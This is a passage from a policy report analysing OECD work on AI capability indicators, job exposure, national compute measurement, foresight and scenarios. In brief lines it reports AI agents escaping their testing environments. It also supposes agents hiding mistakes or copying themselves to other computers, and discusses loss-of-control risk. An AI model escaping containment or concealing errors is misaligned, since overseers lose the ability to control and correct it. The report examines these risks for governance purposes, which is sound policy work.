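| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Handling varied objects amid moderate clutter |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Doing multi-step tasks and working with people |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD attributes partly to the design of the scales. The experts put the steps AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, so the state of the art fell near the middle. The ratings therefore do not necessarily mean that AI was about halfway to human ability. A 3 on one scale is also not equivalent to a 3 on another, because some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

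The ratings also come from different systems. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, earned the 3 for creativity with its surprising strategies in board games, while the OECD considered language models typical level 2 systems. Planning software that follows explicit logical rules led in problem solving. No single system had all nine ratings, so the table poorly describes any AI that a government might want to regulate.

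### The missing update

The ratings cover almost none of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The experts considered a preview version of OpenAI's o1, the first of these models, and still found language models too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. The project team left OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition.

The OECD planned the first update for the beginning of 2026 and wanted to launch a monthly survey of experts that year. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from early 2026, still called the indicators a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as one of the team's two priorities for the year. The OECD does not appear to have published revised ratings since.

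Two years is a long time in AI. The International AI Safety Report added an update between editions because its scientists found a yearly report too slow. Their article in Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explains that reasoning models had gone from a recent development to tools that millions of people used daily.

Some of the OECD's examples are out of date. The example for the highest level of metacognition is an assistant that must find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar, decide how close a match is good enough, and email the file to Jason. AI agents can now do office chores like this. The general description of that level is much more demanding and involves long-term trade-offs between goals and resources, so the example was probably too easy from the start. Judging today's AI by the examples would therefore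 place it higher than judging it by the descriptions.

### Comparing AI with occupations

The team has published results on its other priority for 2026, linking AI's abilities to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI with the requirements of occupations on the nine scales and calculates an "AI Capability Gap index". A small gap means AI is close to what the occupation requires. The OECD intends the measure for studying how AI may affect work, skills and education over the next five to ten years.

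The phrase "total gap index" in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* suggests that the index adds up AI's shortfalls on the nine scales. If so, an occupation that needs level 4 in language and level 3 in social interaction, where AI's published ratings are 3 and 2, would have a gap of (4 − 3) + (3 − 2) = 2, provided AI's ratings meet the occupation's needs on the other seven scales.

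Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any group of occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives figures for several others:

| Group of occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

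The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure and does not use it to predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and the choices of employers and societies. Even as a measure of exposure, the index is limited because it is a sum, which treats every level as an equal step, although the experts designed the levels to differ in kind. Where the gap is small, doing the job may still require several machines that nobody has combined, such as a language model to take a restaurant order and a robot arm to prepare the food. Unless the OECD used newer ratings that it has not published, the index relies on those from November 2024 and probably understates how exposed lawyers and teachers are to today's language models.

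### Human equivalence and dangerous abilities

The OECD built the scales for labour and education policy, but it also suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI. It argues that as long as AI falls short of that benchmark, governments can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence "rather than conjecture".

This is reasonable for a risk such as the replacement of nearly all human workers, which would require AI to do nearly everything people do. It is a bad guide to the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control. A model could break into computer networks without being able to help someone get dressed, which is one of the tasks at level 5 for manipulation. Systems with low ratings can also outperform people. The OECD's example of level 2 in problem solving is software that already does so at planning logistics.

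None of the nine scales covers cyberattacks, deception or a system's ability to copy itself to other computers. These abilities combine skills from several scales, so AI could become much better at any of them without a visible change in the ratings. The scales also measure what AI can do, not what it is inclined to do. Where they include independence, it counts as an achievement. At level 5 for creativity, for example, an AI system has "full agency" and decides what to produce according to its own goals, which someone worried about loss of control would read as a warning. The robotic intelligence scale is a partial exception, since robots at its highest level can refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines.

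Government AI security institutes design their evaluations around possible harms. When two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network, officials learned something specific about a current danger under known conditions, which the OECD's scales could not have shown. The scales are better suited to questions such as whether AI is becoming able to do a nurse's or a mechanic's work, which an institute that looks for catastrophic risks has little reason to study.

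*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 guest post on the OECD's website by the law professor Lee Tiedrich, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that safety evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Test scores can be inflated, and the test environment can differ from real conditions.

In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest post published on 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé mention recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their testing environments. Since nobody can estimate many of these risks reliably, they recommend that governments also reduce society's vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread. This advice is useful whichever measure of AI's abilities a government prefers.

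### The 2026 paper on agentic AI

The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines AI's growing independence more directly. It compares existing definitions of agentic AI, identifies the features that recur most often and relates them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD's AI division prepared the paper, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, and an OECD expert group on agentic AI helped develop it.

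The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the paper, describes an *AI agent* as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools where necessary to reach specific goals. *Agentic AI* generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable settings and with "minimal human supervision".

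For example, an agent might book a flight that its user has described. An agentic system might organise a conference, with one agent hiring the venue, another negotiating with caterers and a third paying the bills. The agent's user can easily check the flight before paying, but the system's user may see only the final result, after the agents have made hundreds of decisions among themselves.

By this definition, weak oversight is a normal feature of agentic AI, yet the paper deals mainly with definitions and uptake and has no chapter on how people should supervise or stop such systems. Nearly half of the respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used AI agents or planned to, although developers also saw room for improvement in security, privacy and accuracy. The OECD leaves it to later research to determine where safeguards and standards would work best. It suggests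 that future work could classify systems by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Classifying them by autonomy would fill a gap in the Capability Indicators, particularly if it also recorded whether a person can interrupt the system before it finishes.

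## How the OECD measures national AI compute

Governments need to know how much AI computing power their countries have. Those that limit training compute need to know where large training runs could take place, and those that want their universities and companies to build AI need to know whether they have the computers to do it. When the OECD looked into this in 2022, it found that no country had enough data to say how much AI computing power it had.

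Location matters even though customers can rent computing power over the internet. Officials can inspect or regulate a data centre in their own country far more easily than one abroad. Data centres also bring investment, and applications such as voice assistants respond faster when the computers are nearby.

### The 2023 blueprint

*A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) sets out what governments would need to find out about their AI compute. A committee of member governments approved the text in December 2022, which gives it more standing than a working paper. The expert group that advised on it had three co-chairs: Keith Strier of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips; Jack Clark of Anthropic, who also attended the closed workshop of October 2022; and Tamsin Heath, a British official. Nvidia profits when governments decide they need more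 computing power, but the blueprint recommends no particular amount and notes that even a good laptop can help students and junior researchers.

The OECD defines AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support AI work efficiently. A stack is a set of layers that work together, such as chips, memory, networks and programs. The definition covers both training and inference, on anything from a supercomputer to a phone. It is sensible, but it makes a country's total compute hard to calculate, and the experts found no single unit that measured all of it.

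The blueprint has three basic questions for each country: how much AI compute it has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. More detailed questions come under three headings. Capacity concerns supply and demand, now and in the future. Effectiveness concerns whether people can use the compute well, which takes skilled staff, suitable laws and affordable access. Resilience concerns ownership, supply chains, the electricity grid, environmental damage and which country's law applies. A country with a new supercomputer but few engineers able to run it would do well on capacity but badly on effectiveness. The OECD treated compute as a source of productivity and growth, and none of its questions is about supervising dangerous training runs.

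Several obstacles explain why no official statistic existed. The same machine can forecast the weather and train AI models, so a count of computers doesn't show how much of their work is AI. Google estimated that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its energy use from 2019 to 2021. A French company may rent servers in Ireland from an American provider, and statisticians would have to decide which country to credit with the compute. The few companies that own most of the hardware often treat the figures as trade secrets. Many users also don't know how much compute they have. In an OECD survey with 118 complete responses, only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute, 31% said they did not, and the rest did so irregularly or didn't know.

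The nearest substitute was the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. In November 2022 China had 32% of the machines on the list and the United States 25%. But the United States had 44% of the total performance and China 11%.

The OECD found gaps in six areas. National AI strategies rarely took compute into account. Countries lacked common standards for collecting data, knew little about how much compute AI systems needed (especially after training), and could not separate AI compute from general computing. They also had poor information on skills and supply chains. The OECD's later measurements cover only the supply of compute for rent, so they fill only a small part of these gaps.

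### From cloud regions to country groups

In 2025, Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, presented a method that the OECD had developed with Oxford researchers. It covers the public cloud, meaning computing power that companies rent to any paying customer. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the providers. A pilot in October 2023 covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The full method covers nine providers with more than 70% of world spending on public clouds, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*.
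2. List each provider's *cloud regions*, which are groups of linked data centres near a particular city, and match them with countries.
3. Record which AI chips customers can rent in each region. The pilot looked for five Nvidia models, including the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023.
4. Group countries by the most advanced chip on offer.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, published the pilot's results for each country and named the groups:

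| Group | Best chip on offer | Countries and territories | OECD members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North (suited to training) | A100 or H100 | 17 | 13 |
| Compute South (suited to running models) | V100 | 13 | 4 |
| Compute Desert | None of the five | All others | 21 |

The pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries and territories, and 101 of them offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States 22, together almost half. The United States was well ahead in quality, with eight of the nine regions that offered the H100. The ninth was in the Netherlands. China had none, because American export controls had covered the H100 since its launch.

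A later count found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. The rise from 17 to 24 may not all be growth, because the researchers also counted European providers such as OVHcloud.

The OECD has since automated the work for its website with a program that queries the systems of seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and the smaller European company Exoscale. According to the OECD, the program checks *availability zones*, which are subdivisions of regions, and sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run them, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are no use for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip.

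Suppose a country has four zones. The best chip is an H100 (Tier 1) in one, a V100 (Tier 2) in another and a T4 (Tier 3) in a third, while the fourth has none. A quarter of its zones are in Tier 1. If a provider opens a fifth zone without AI chips, this share falls to 20%, although the country has lost no chips. Tier 1 is also broad, since it includes both the A100 and the B300, a 2025 chip several times as fast. Google's TPU v3 appears in two tiers on the OECD's list.

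### Finland's missing supercomputer

In October 2023, the six providers had one cloud region in Finland, and it offered none of the five chips, so Finland belonged to the Compute Desert. Sweden had two regions, one of which offered the A100, so it belonged to the Compute North.

The Finnish town of Kajaani is home to LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 chips designed by AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. The pilot left LUMI out because it is a public research facility, not a commercial cloud. The OECD's newer list includes AMD chips, but LUMI would still be missing for the same reason. Finland's share of LUMI is also hard to determine, since the machine belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments. The blueprint had warned that shared facilities would cause this problem.

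The method records only whether a type of chip is available in a region, so it can't show whether Sweden's one region had thousands of A100s or a few dozen. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, but none would or could give numbers. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

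Companies' own data centres are a bigger omission. Meta trained some of its Llama models in private clusters, and its chief executive spoke of investing in 340,000 A100s and H100s. Many smaller clouds are missing too. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, studied 19 alternative AI cloud providers in the EU market, and only one of them, Exoscale, is among the OECD's seven.

### Epoch AI's estimates of quantity

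The research group Epoch AI tries to estimate how much computing power there is. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it uses customs records and domestic production figures to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into "H100 equivalents" based on their top speed in a simple kind of arithmetic. It has also compared the total performance of the AI clusters it knows of in each country, as Epoch AI did in May 2025. The results look very different from a count of cloud regions:

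| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Performance of AI clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Computing power of chips received since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |

Some of the difference may come from the dates, but most of it is probably due to the size of the data centres, which a simple count ignores. For example, Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

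Epoch's figures are also uncertain, particularly for China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch's data and treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Their reliance on a private research group for these numbers suggests that official statistics have improved little since the blueprint.

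### Planning investment

According to the pilot, researchers in the 21 OECD members in the Compute Desert had to rent AI chips abroad or find them outside the big public clouds. This may not be a problem, since experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers can usually train models in distant data centres with little loss of performance. The main exception is training on sensitive data that may not leave the country. Distance matters more for running models, which helps to explain why the older V100s were spread more evenly around the world.

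More domestic compute may also fail to help the people who need it. In the OECD's 2022 survey, 44% of respondents chose cost as the main barrier to getting AI compute, and only 13% chose availability. A government could lower the cost to users by subsidising rented compute, without building anything.

For countries that decide to build compute, the blueprint distinguishes "scaling up", or building a few very large systems for the most complex models, from "scaling out", or building many smaller ones for teaching and research. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out by helping universities install small clusters. A map of supply does little to help a country choose between the two, because it contains no information on what local users need.

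Governments are spending heavily anyway. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts more government AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The figures governments might use also go out of date quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate it grows about 36-fold in three years, so the 2023 pilot is a poor basis for a 2026 budget.

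### Dependence on foreign companies

All six providers in the pilot were American or Chinese. Every cloud region the pilot counted in France or Japan therefore belonged to a foreign company, including those that put the two countries in the Compute North. Both the host country and the provider's home country may claim authority over a foreign-owned data centre. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, American law enforcement can demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

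*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, and the operators of another 36% could not be identified. American companies therefore accounted for three-quarters of the investment in projects with a known operator. Investment is only a rough guide to computing power, and public information on Chinese projects is scarce, but the figures still show that a country can pay for a data centre on its own soil and depend on a foreign company to run it.

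Ownership is also concentrated worldwide. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta and Oracle are not among the OECD's seven providers. For governments worried about concentration of power, one of the ten priority risks, these figures are more useful than the OECD's. The OECD already collects its data by provider, so with little extra work it could narrow this gap by publishing how much of each country's cloud belongs to foreign companies.

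### Why an inventory cannot verify a training run

Oversight became a reason for measuring compute after the blueprint. The OECD's account of its 2025 method gives "compute governance" as one reason to track where compute is located, because a government can enforce rules on data centres in its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country in the Compute North could require developers to pass an audit of their algorithms and data before training models there. An inventory would help officials find the companies they need to contact. Norway goes further and requires data centre operators to register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

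To verify a training run, a regulator would need to know how many chips ran it, for how long and for whom. The OECD's method records a region with one A100 the same way as a region with 10,000, although only the second could reach the EU's compute threshold within months.

Even an exact count of chips would show only what a data centre could do, because the same chips can train one large model, train hundreds of small ones or answer users' questions. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models. Its *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading developers use chips they don't own, so a list of owners would not identify them. A developer could also split a training run between countries, or finish it between two updates of the inventory.

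These limits matter most for loss of control, since a government would want to know about a dangerous run before it ended. Only the developer or the data centre operator could provide that information in time.

### Compute providers as banks

This is why the Expert Group member's idea is attractive. According to the OECD, the member asked whether compute providers could act like banks that block suspicious card payments, but did not say what the warning signs would be. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe a wider role for data centre operators, who could keep records, check developers' commitments on compute and enforce regulations.

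A provider is well placed to do some of this because it knows who is paying, how many chips they have rented and for how long. But banks can learn what a suspicious payment looks like from millions of past frauds, and nobody has a comparable record of dangerous training runs. A provider can see that a job is large, but to find out whether it is dangerous, it might have to examine the customer's code and data, which could expose trade secrets and personal information. Mistakenly blocking a card is usually an inconvenience, but mistakenly suspending a hospital's diagnostic system could harm patients.

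Some providers would also have conflicts of interest. Google develops leading models on its own chips, so it would be supervising itself, and Microsoft and Amazon have partnerships with the developers they would have to report. Customers could split a job among several providers or move it to a country with laxer rules. Governments outside the United States might also object to giving American companies the power to cut off their hospitals and universities, especially if the US government could tell those companies when to use it.

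A narrower rule requiring providers to tell a public authority about unusually large orders would avoid many of these problems. Providers would need only their billing records, and officials would decide whether to intervene. Developers that own their chips would have to report their own large runs, as the EU already requires for models above its compute threshold.

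## Strategic foresight, anticipatory governance and forecasting at the OECD

Governments have to make decisions about AI systems that do not exist yet. *Strategic foresight* means exploring several plausible futures to test present policies. *Forecasting* means estimating how probable an event is. *Anticipatory governance* is the wider practice of acting on early signs of trouble while a technology is still easy to change.

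Suppose an energy ministry expects AI companies to build many more data centres. With foresight, its officials would imagine demand for AI stalling, growing steadily or soaring, and check whether their grid plan works in each case. With forecasting, they might estimate a 30% chance that data centres will use twice as much electricity by 2030. With anticipatory governance, they might require new data centres to be able to cut their consumption at peak times, before companies build dozens without that ability.

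The OECD uses "strategic foresight" more loosely. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists expert surveys that produce timelines for AI milestones among the methods of strategic foresight, alongside scenarios and horizon scanning, a broad search for early signs of change. Yet it also includes an OECD definition in which the aim of foresight is not to "get the future right" but to widen the range of futures that people consider. A timeline is an attempt to get the future right, so it belongs with forecasting.

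### The Collingridge dilemma

Anticipatory governance is a response to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's development, governments can still change its course but know too little about its effects to choose the right rules. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology as it is.

In a presentation, Winickoff (2023), an OECD official, describes the risks of governments acting too early or too late. If they act early, they may adopt misguided rules or restrict innovation unnecessarily. If they act late, changing course may be expensive, difficult and slow, or their solution may come after the damage is done.

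Compute thresholds are an example of the first problem, since they don't account for improvements that developers make after training. Loss of control is an extreme example of the second. Acting late is usually harder, but after a loss of control it might be impossible. This is a strong reason to act early, although it doesn't help a government decide which rule to adopt.

The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) describes predicting a technology's path as "notoriously difficult or even impossible". The OECD therefore proposes exploring several possible paths and favouring principles and guidelines that governments can adapt. Flexible rules make early mistakes easier to correct, but they also give companies a continuing opportunity to lobby for weaker ones.

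### The 2024 framework and an AI agent

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements. They apply to AI and to other fields such as synthetic biology and quantum technologies. The table applies them to an invented case in which a company wants to sell an AI agent that can run an office's computer systems for days without supervision.

| Element | What the OECD recommends | The office agent |
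|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Choose the values a technology should respect and build them in from the start | Officials decide that staff must always be able to stop the agent, and the company designs it accordingly |
| Strategic intelligence | Look for early signs, assess risks and explore possible futures | A public institute studies incidents with simpler agents and tests whether this one hides its mistakes |
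| Stakeholder engagement | Involve society early, without letting vested interests dominate | Office workers, small firms and security specialists comment before the rules are final |
| Agile regulation | Experiment with rules, focus on outcomes and revise regularly | A few firms use the agent under supervision, and the regulator then adjusts its rules |
| International co-operation | Develop shared evidence and common norms | Countries exchange incident reports, because the same agent works in all of them |

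The supervised trial would need the most care. Perset and colleagues describe "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test new products with exemptions from some legal requirements, typically for about six months. Unlike a sandbox in computing, which is a closed environment that a program should not be able to leave, a regulatory sandbox only relaxes the law and does not contain the product. That may be fine for a payment app, but it is a poor safeguard against an agent that might copy itself to other computers. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may lack the technical expertise to run these trials.

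Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported in April 2024 that science ministers meeting in Paris had endorsed the framework after sudden advances in AI alarmed them. According to the OECD's *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance*, ministers "welcomed" it, which sounds weaker. China sent representatives below ministerial level and did not endorse the framework.

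Perset and colleagues' paper, which the Digital Policy Committee approved in December 2024, applies the five elements to AI mainly by listing what the OECD already does: the AI Principles for values, the incident monitor and the Expert Group for intelligence, and public consultations for engagement. But a framework that fits every existing activity is little help in finding what is missing. The paper reprints the Expert Group's ten priority risks, but none of its five chapters is about catastrophic risk or loss of control.

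The OECD suggests that where regulation is already developing, as in AI, governance may be more about filling gaps and co-ordinating. This is reasonable for facial recognition or hiring software, but less convincing for systems that might evade human control, because governments do not yet have reliable tests or a body of rules for them.

### Desirable and undesirable futures

The Expert Group's work was meant to include foresight from the start. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) names scenarios as a way for members to imagine different futures and respond to them. In September 2023, Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit presented six features of desirable futures and six of undesirable ones, based on the early survey results. According to the OECD, the desirable futures have:

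- controlled training and deployment of high-risk models
- strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI
- international co-operation on safety and ethics
- widely shared benefits
- controls on excessive concentrations of power
- an empowered public, with democratic and civil society oversight.

Most of the undesirable features reverse these. The lists are closer to a set of goals than to scenarios, because they don't explain how the world would reach either kind of future. Hobbs told members that the OECD would turn the lists into scenarios for the next meeting and use those to identify policies that lead towards the good futures and away from the bad ones.

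Loss of control does not appear by name. The OECD's filter for actionability makes sense for finding useful policies, but it works less well for testing whether governments are ready for a shock, because a danger they can do little about may be the one that exposes their weaknesses.

Members wanted the scenarios to reflect differences between countries. The same technology might have very different effects in an industrial democracy and in a poorer country with no say in international rules. One expert added that where a risk has already begun to materialise, a scenario should cover how it develops rather than whether it will occur.

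The group held its scenario session on 9 November 2023, at its third meeting. A summary and a video of the session are on the OECD's AI Futures page. In June 2024 the OECD described such exercises as a way to find routes to positive futures and actions that might avoid negative ones. The exercises work back from a goal rather than testing an existing policy against several futures. This can reveal policies that nobody has proposed, but participants who already know the outcome may underestimate the obstacles.

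At the June 2024 meeting, one member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. For example, language models might become far more capable but still invent facts. Changing only a few abilities makes it easier to see which one creates the need for which policy. Other members asked what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, and several wanted separate work on AGI, including the risk that people would struggle to keep control of it. Some objected that AGI already got too much attention. Studying mediocre futures would avoid this dispute but leave out the sudden, general advance that the other members feared.

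### The Global Strategy Group

The OECD's Global Strategy Group, which brings together high-level officials from national capitals, met on 15–16 October 2024 to discuss the future of AI governance. The OECD reports that co-chair Michael Schönstein told the Expert Group at its next meeting that the Expert Group's scenarios had been a key input to that discussion.

Canada and Greece chaired the discussion, which lasted a day and a half. In the first part, OECD members, candidate countries, GPAI members, other governments, business and trade unions discussed global AI governance, with a focus on emerging and developing economies. In the second, OECD members alone discussed what the scenarios meant for the organisation. Two themes, both conventional for the OECD, ran through every scenario. One covered sustainable development, productivity, jobs and social cohesion, and the other covered competitive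 markets and shifts in global power.

In its account of the meeting, the OECD writes that the discussions "helped shape the strategic direction" of its AI work, but it does not name a decision that changed. One effect appeared a month later, when members of the Expert Group broadly agreed that they could produce scenarios better than others could. They asked for scenarios of future AI abilities, which led to the 2026 scenarios paper, and for scenarios of AI's impact on particular sectors.

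### The Hypermind forecasts

Scenarios cannot show which future is more likely. In 2024 the Strategic Foresight Unit tried to estimate this with the forecasting company Hypermind. Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence* describes an earlier project with Johns Hopkins University that combined disease outbreak forecasts from hundreds of public health professionals with those from the company's best forecasters.

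The OECD exercise had a similar design. AI experts would estimate the probability of benefits and risks that the Expert Group had identified. The OECD would compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people who have predicted events well in the past but are not necessarily AI experts. Rafał Kierzenkowski, the OECD's senior counsellor for foresight, told the Expert Group in June 2024 that members would receive invitations in July. He described the exercise as experimental, because the method was new to the OECD.

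The OECD's summary of that meeting does not include the forecasting questions, and neither its summary of the November meeting nor its AI Futures page reports any results. However, Hypermind's *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence* lists *Futures of Global AI Governance*, the Global Strategy Group's 2024 paper, among research "with or about Hypermind". The forecasts may therefore have informed the October discussion, but the listing alone does not show how, or whether they changed any official's mind.

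Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the comparison was worth making. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. On AI, both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the scores that language models actually achieved:

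| Test | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Forecasts like these, unlike scenarios, can be scored once the outcome is known. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0. For MMLU, the experts would score (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.072)² = 0.86. A single result proves little, but scores over dozens of questions show whose judgement to trust.

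The results of a single-round OECD exercise would go out of date quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) instead surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, so it can show how their opinions change as well as how they differ.

### Scenarios with or without probabilities

The case for leaving out probabilities rests on *deep uncertainty*, where people cannot agree on how a system works or how likely its possible outcomes are. Advanced AI fits this description. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk tried to understand one another's reasons. The worried participants, all subject experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

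Combining such figures can produce false precision. Their simple average is about 10%. Forecasters often prefer to average the odds geometrically, which gives 1.7%:

√(0.20/0.80 × 0.0012/0.9988) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%

The two methods' results differ by a factor of six, and neither matches what either camp believes. Officials can use scenarios to study the dangerous future without first settling this argument, and to look for policies that work reasonably well in all the futures. Training regulators to understand AI, for instance, would be useful whether progress stalls or accelerates.

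The objection is that many policies are useful only in some futures, and a government cannot pay for all of them. A hypothetical emergency shutdown system for data centres, for example, would cost €1 billion and prevent €100 billion of damage if an AI system escaped control, but otherwise do nothing. On expected cost alone, it would be worth buying if the chance of an escape were above 1%. If each camp gave an escape the same probability as it gave an existential catastrophe, one would expect a benefit of €20 billion and the other €120 million. A vivid description of an escape would not help the finance ministry choose between these figures.

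When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may still supply their own, by treating four scenarios as equally likely or assuming that the truth lies in the middle. Scenario writers also judge likelihood when they decide which futures are plausible enough to include. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents five scenarios built from six major uncertainties. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, so the office had to leave out most of them.

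A government can avoid part of the problem by calculating the break-even probability, as in the shutdown example. Officials then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 1%, which is easier than agreeing on a number. This settles the decision when the break-even point is well outside the range of serious estimates. Here it lies between the two camps' estimates, so the decision still depends on how much caution the government thinks it owes the public. Forecasts are more useful for nearer-term questions, such as when AI agents will reach a certain ability, because officials can check the forecasters' record and revise their plans.

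### Evidence that foresight changes decisions

There is much more evidence that governments use foresight than that it changes what they do. GO-Science writes that its 2023 AI scenarios "have been used widely across government and are in regular demand". But GO-Science is describing its own work, and a department can use a scenario in a workshop without changing its budget or laws. The OECD's claim about the Global Strategy Group has the same weakness.

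An OECD paper on foresight in government lists five conditions, beyond good scenarios, for making foresight a normal part of government: demand, capacity, institutions, embeddedness and feedback. Decision-makers have to want the work, staff have to know how to do it, and somebody has to connect it to real decisions and learn from the results. The Expert Group met the capacity condition more clearly than the others, since it advised governments but had no decisions of its own to make.

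Stronger evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The OECD could ask officials to rank a set of policies, or divide a fixed budget among them, before a scenario session, after it, and a year later. It could give some officials an ordinary briefing instead, to test whether the scenarios themselves caused any change.

Chile acted early on a different technology. In 2021 it added "neurorights" to its constitution to protect people from devices that read brain activity, well before such devices were common. According to Science|Business, the country's supreme court later ordered a company to delete brain data. Chile's example shows that a government can act in anticipation and affect a company's conduct, but not that a foresight exercise prompted the change. Chile's science minister told the Paris meeting in 2024 that her ministry was still working out how to turn the constitutional right into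 enforceable rules.

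## Four scenarios of AI progress to 2030

In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues published a working paper with the scenarios that the Expert Group had asked for. They describe four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, and consider all four plausible. The outcomes range from AI much like that of 2025 to AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Progress in the ten months since has made part of that range hard to defend.

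### Sources and interviews

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research on AI progress, interviewed nine experts and used foresight methods such as horizon scanning. They also extended past trends to 2030, mainly to make the scenarios more concrete. Their evidence stops in October 2025. They refined the scenarios after the Expert Group reviewed them.

Eight of the nine interviewees held university posts and the ninth worked for the UK AI Security Institute, so none represented the companies that build the leading models. The academics included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn publicly about losing control of AI. The interviewers asked eight questions, including when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would outperform people at most things, but they asked none about danger.

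The experts expected fast progress in mathematics, programming and digital assistants. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity and open-ended tasks, especially where results are hard to check.

### What could slow AI down or speed it up

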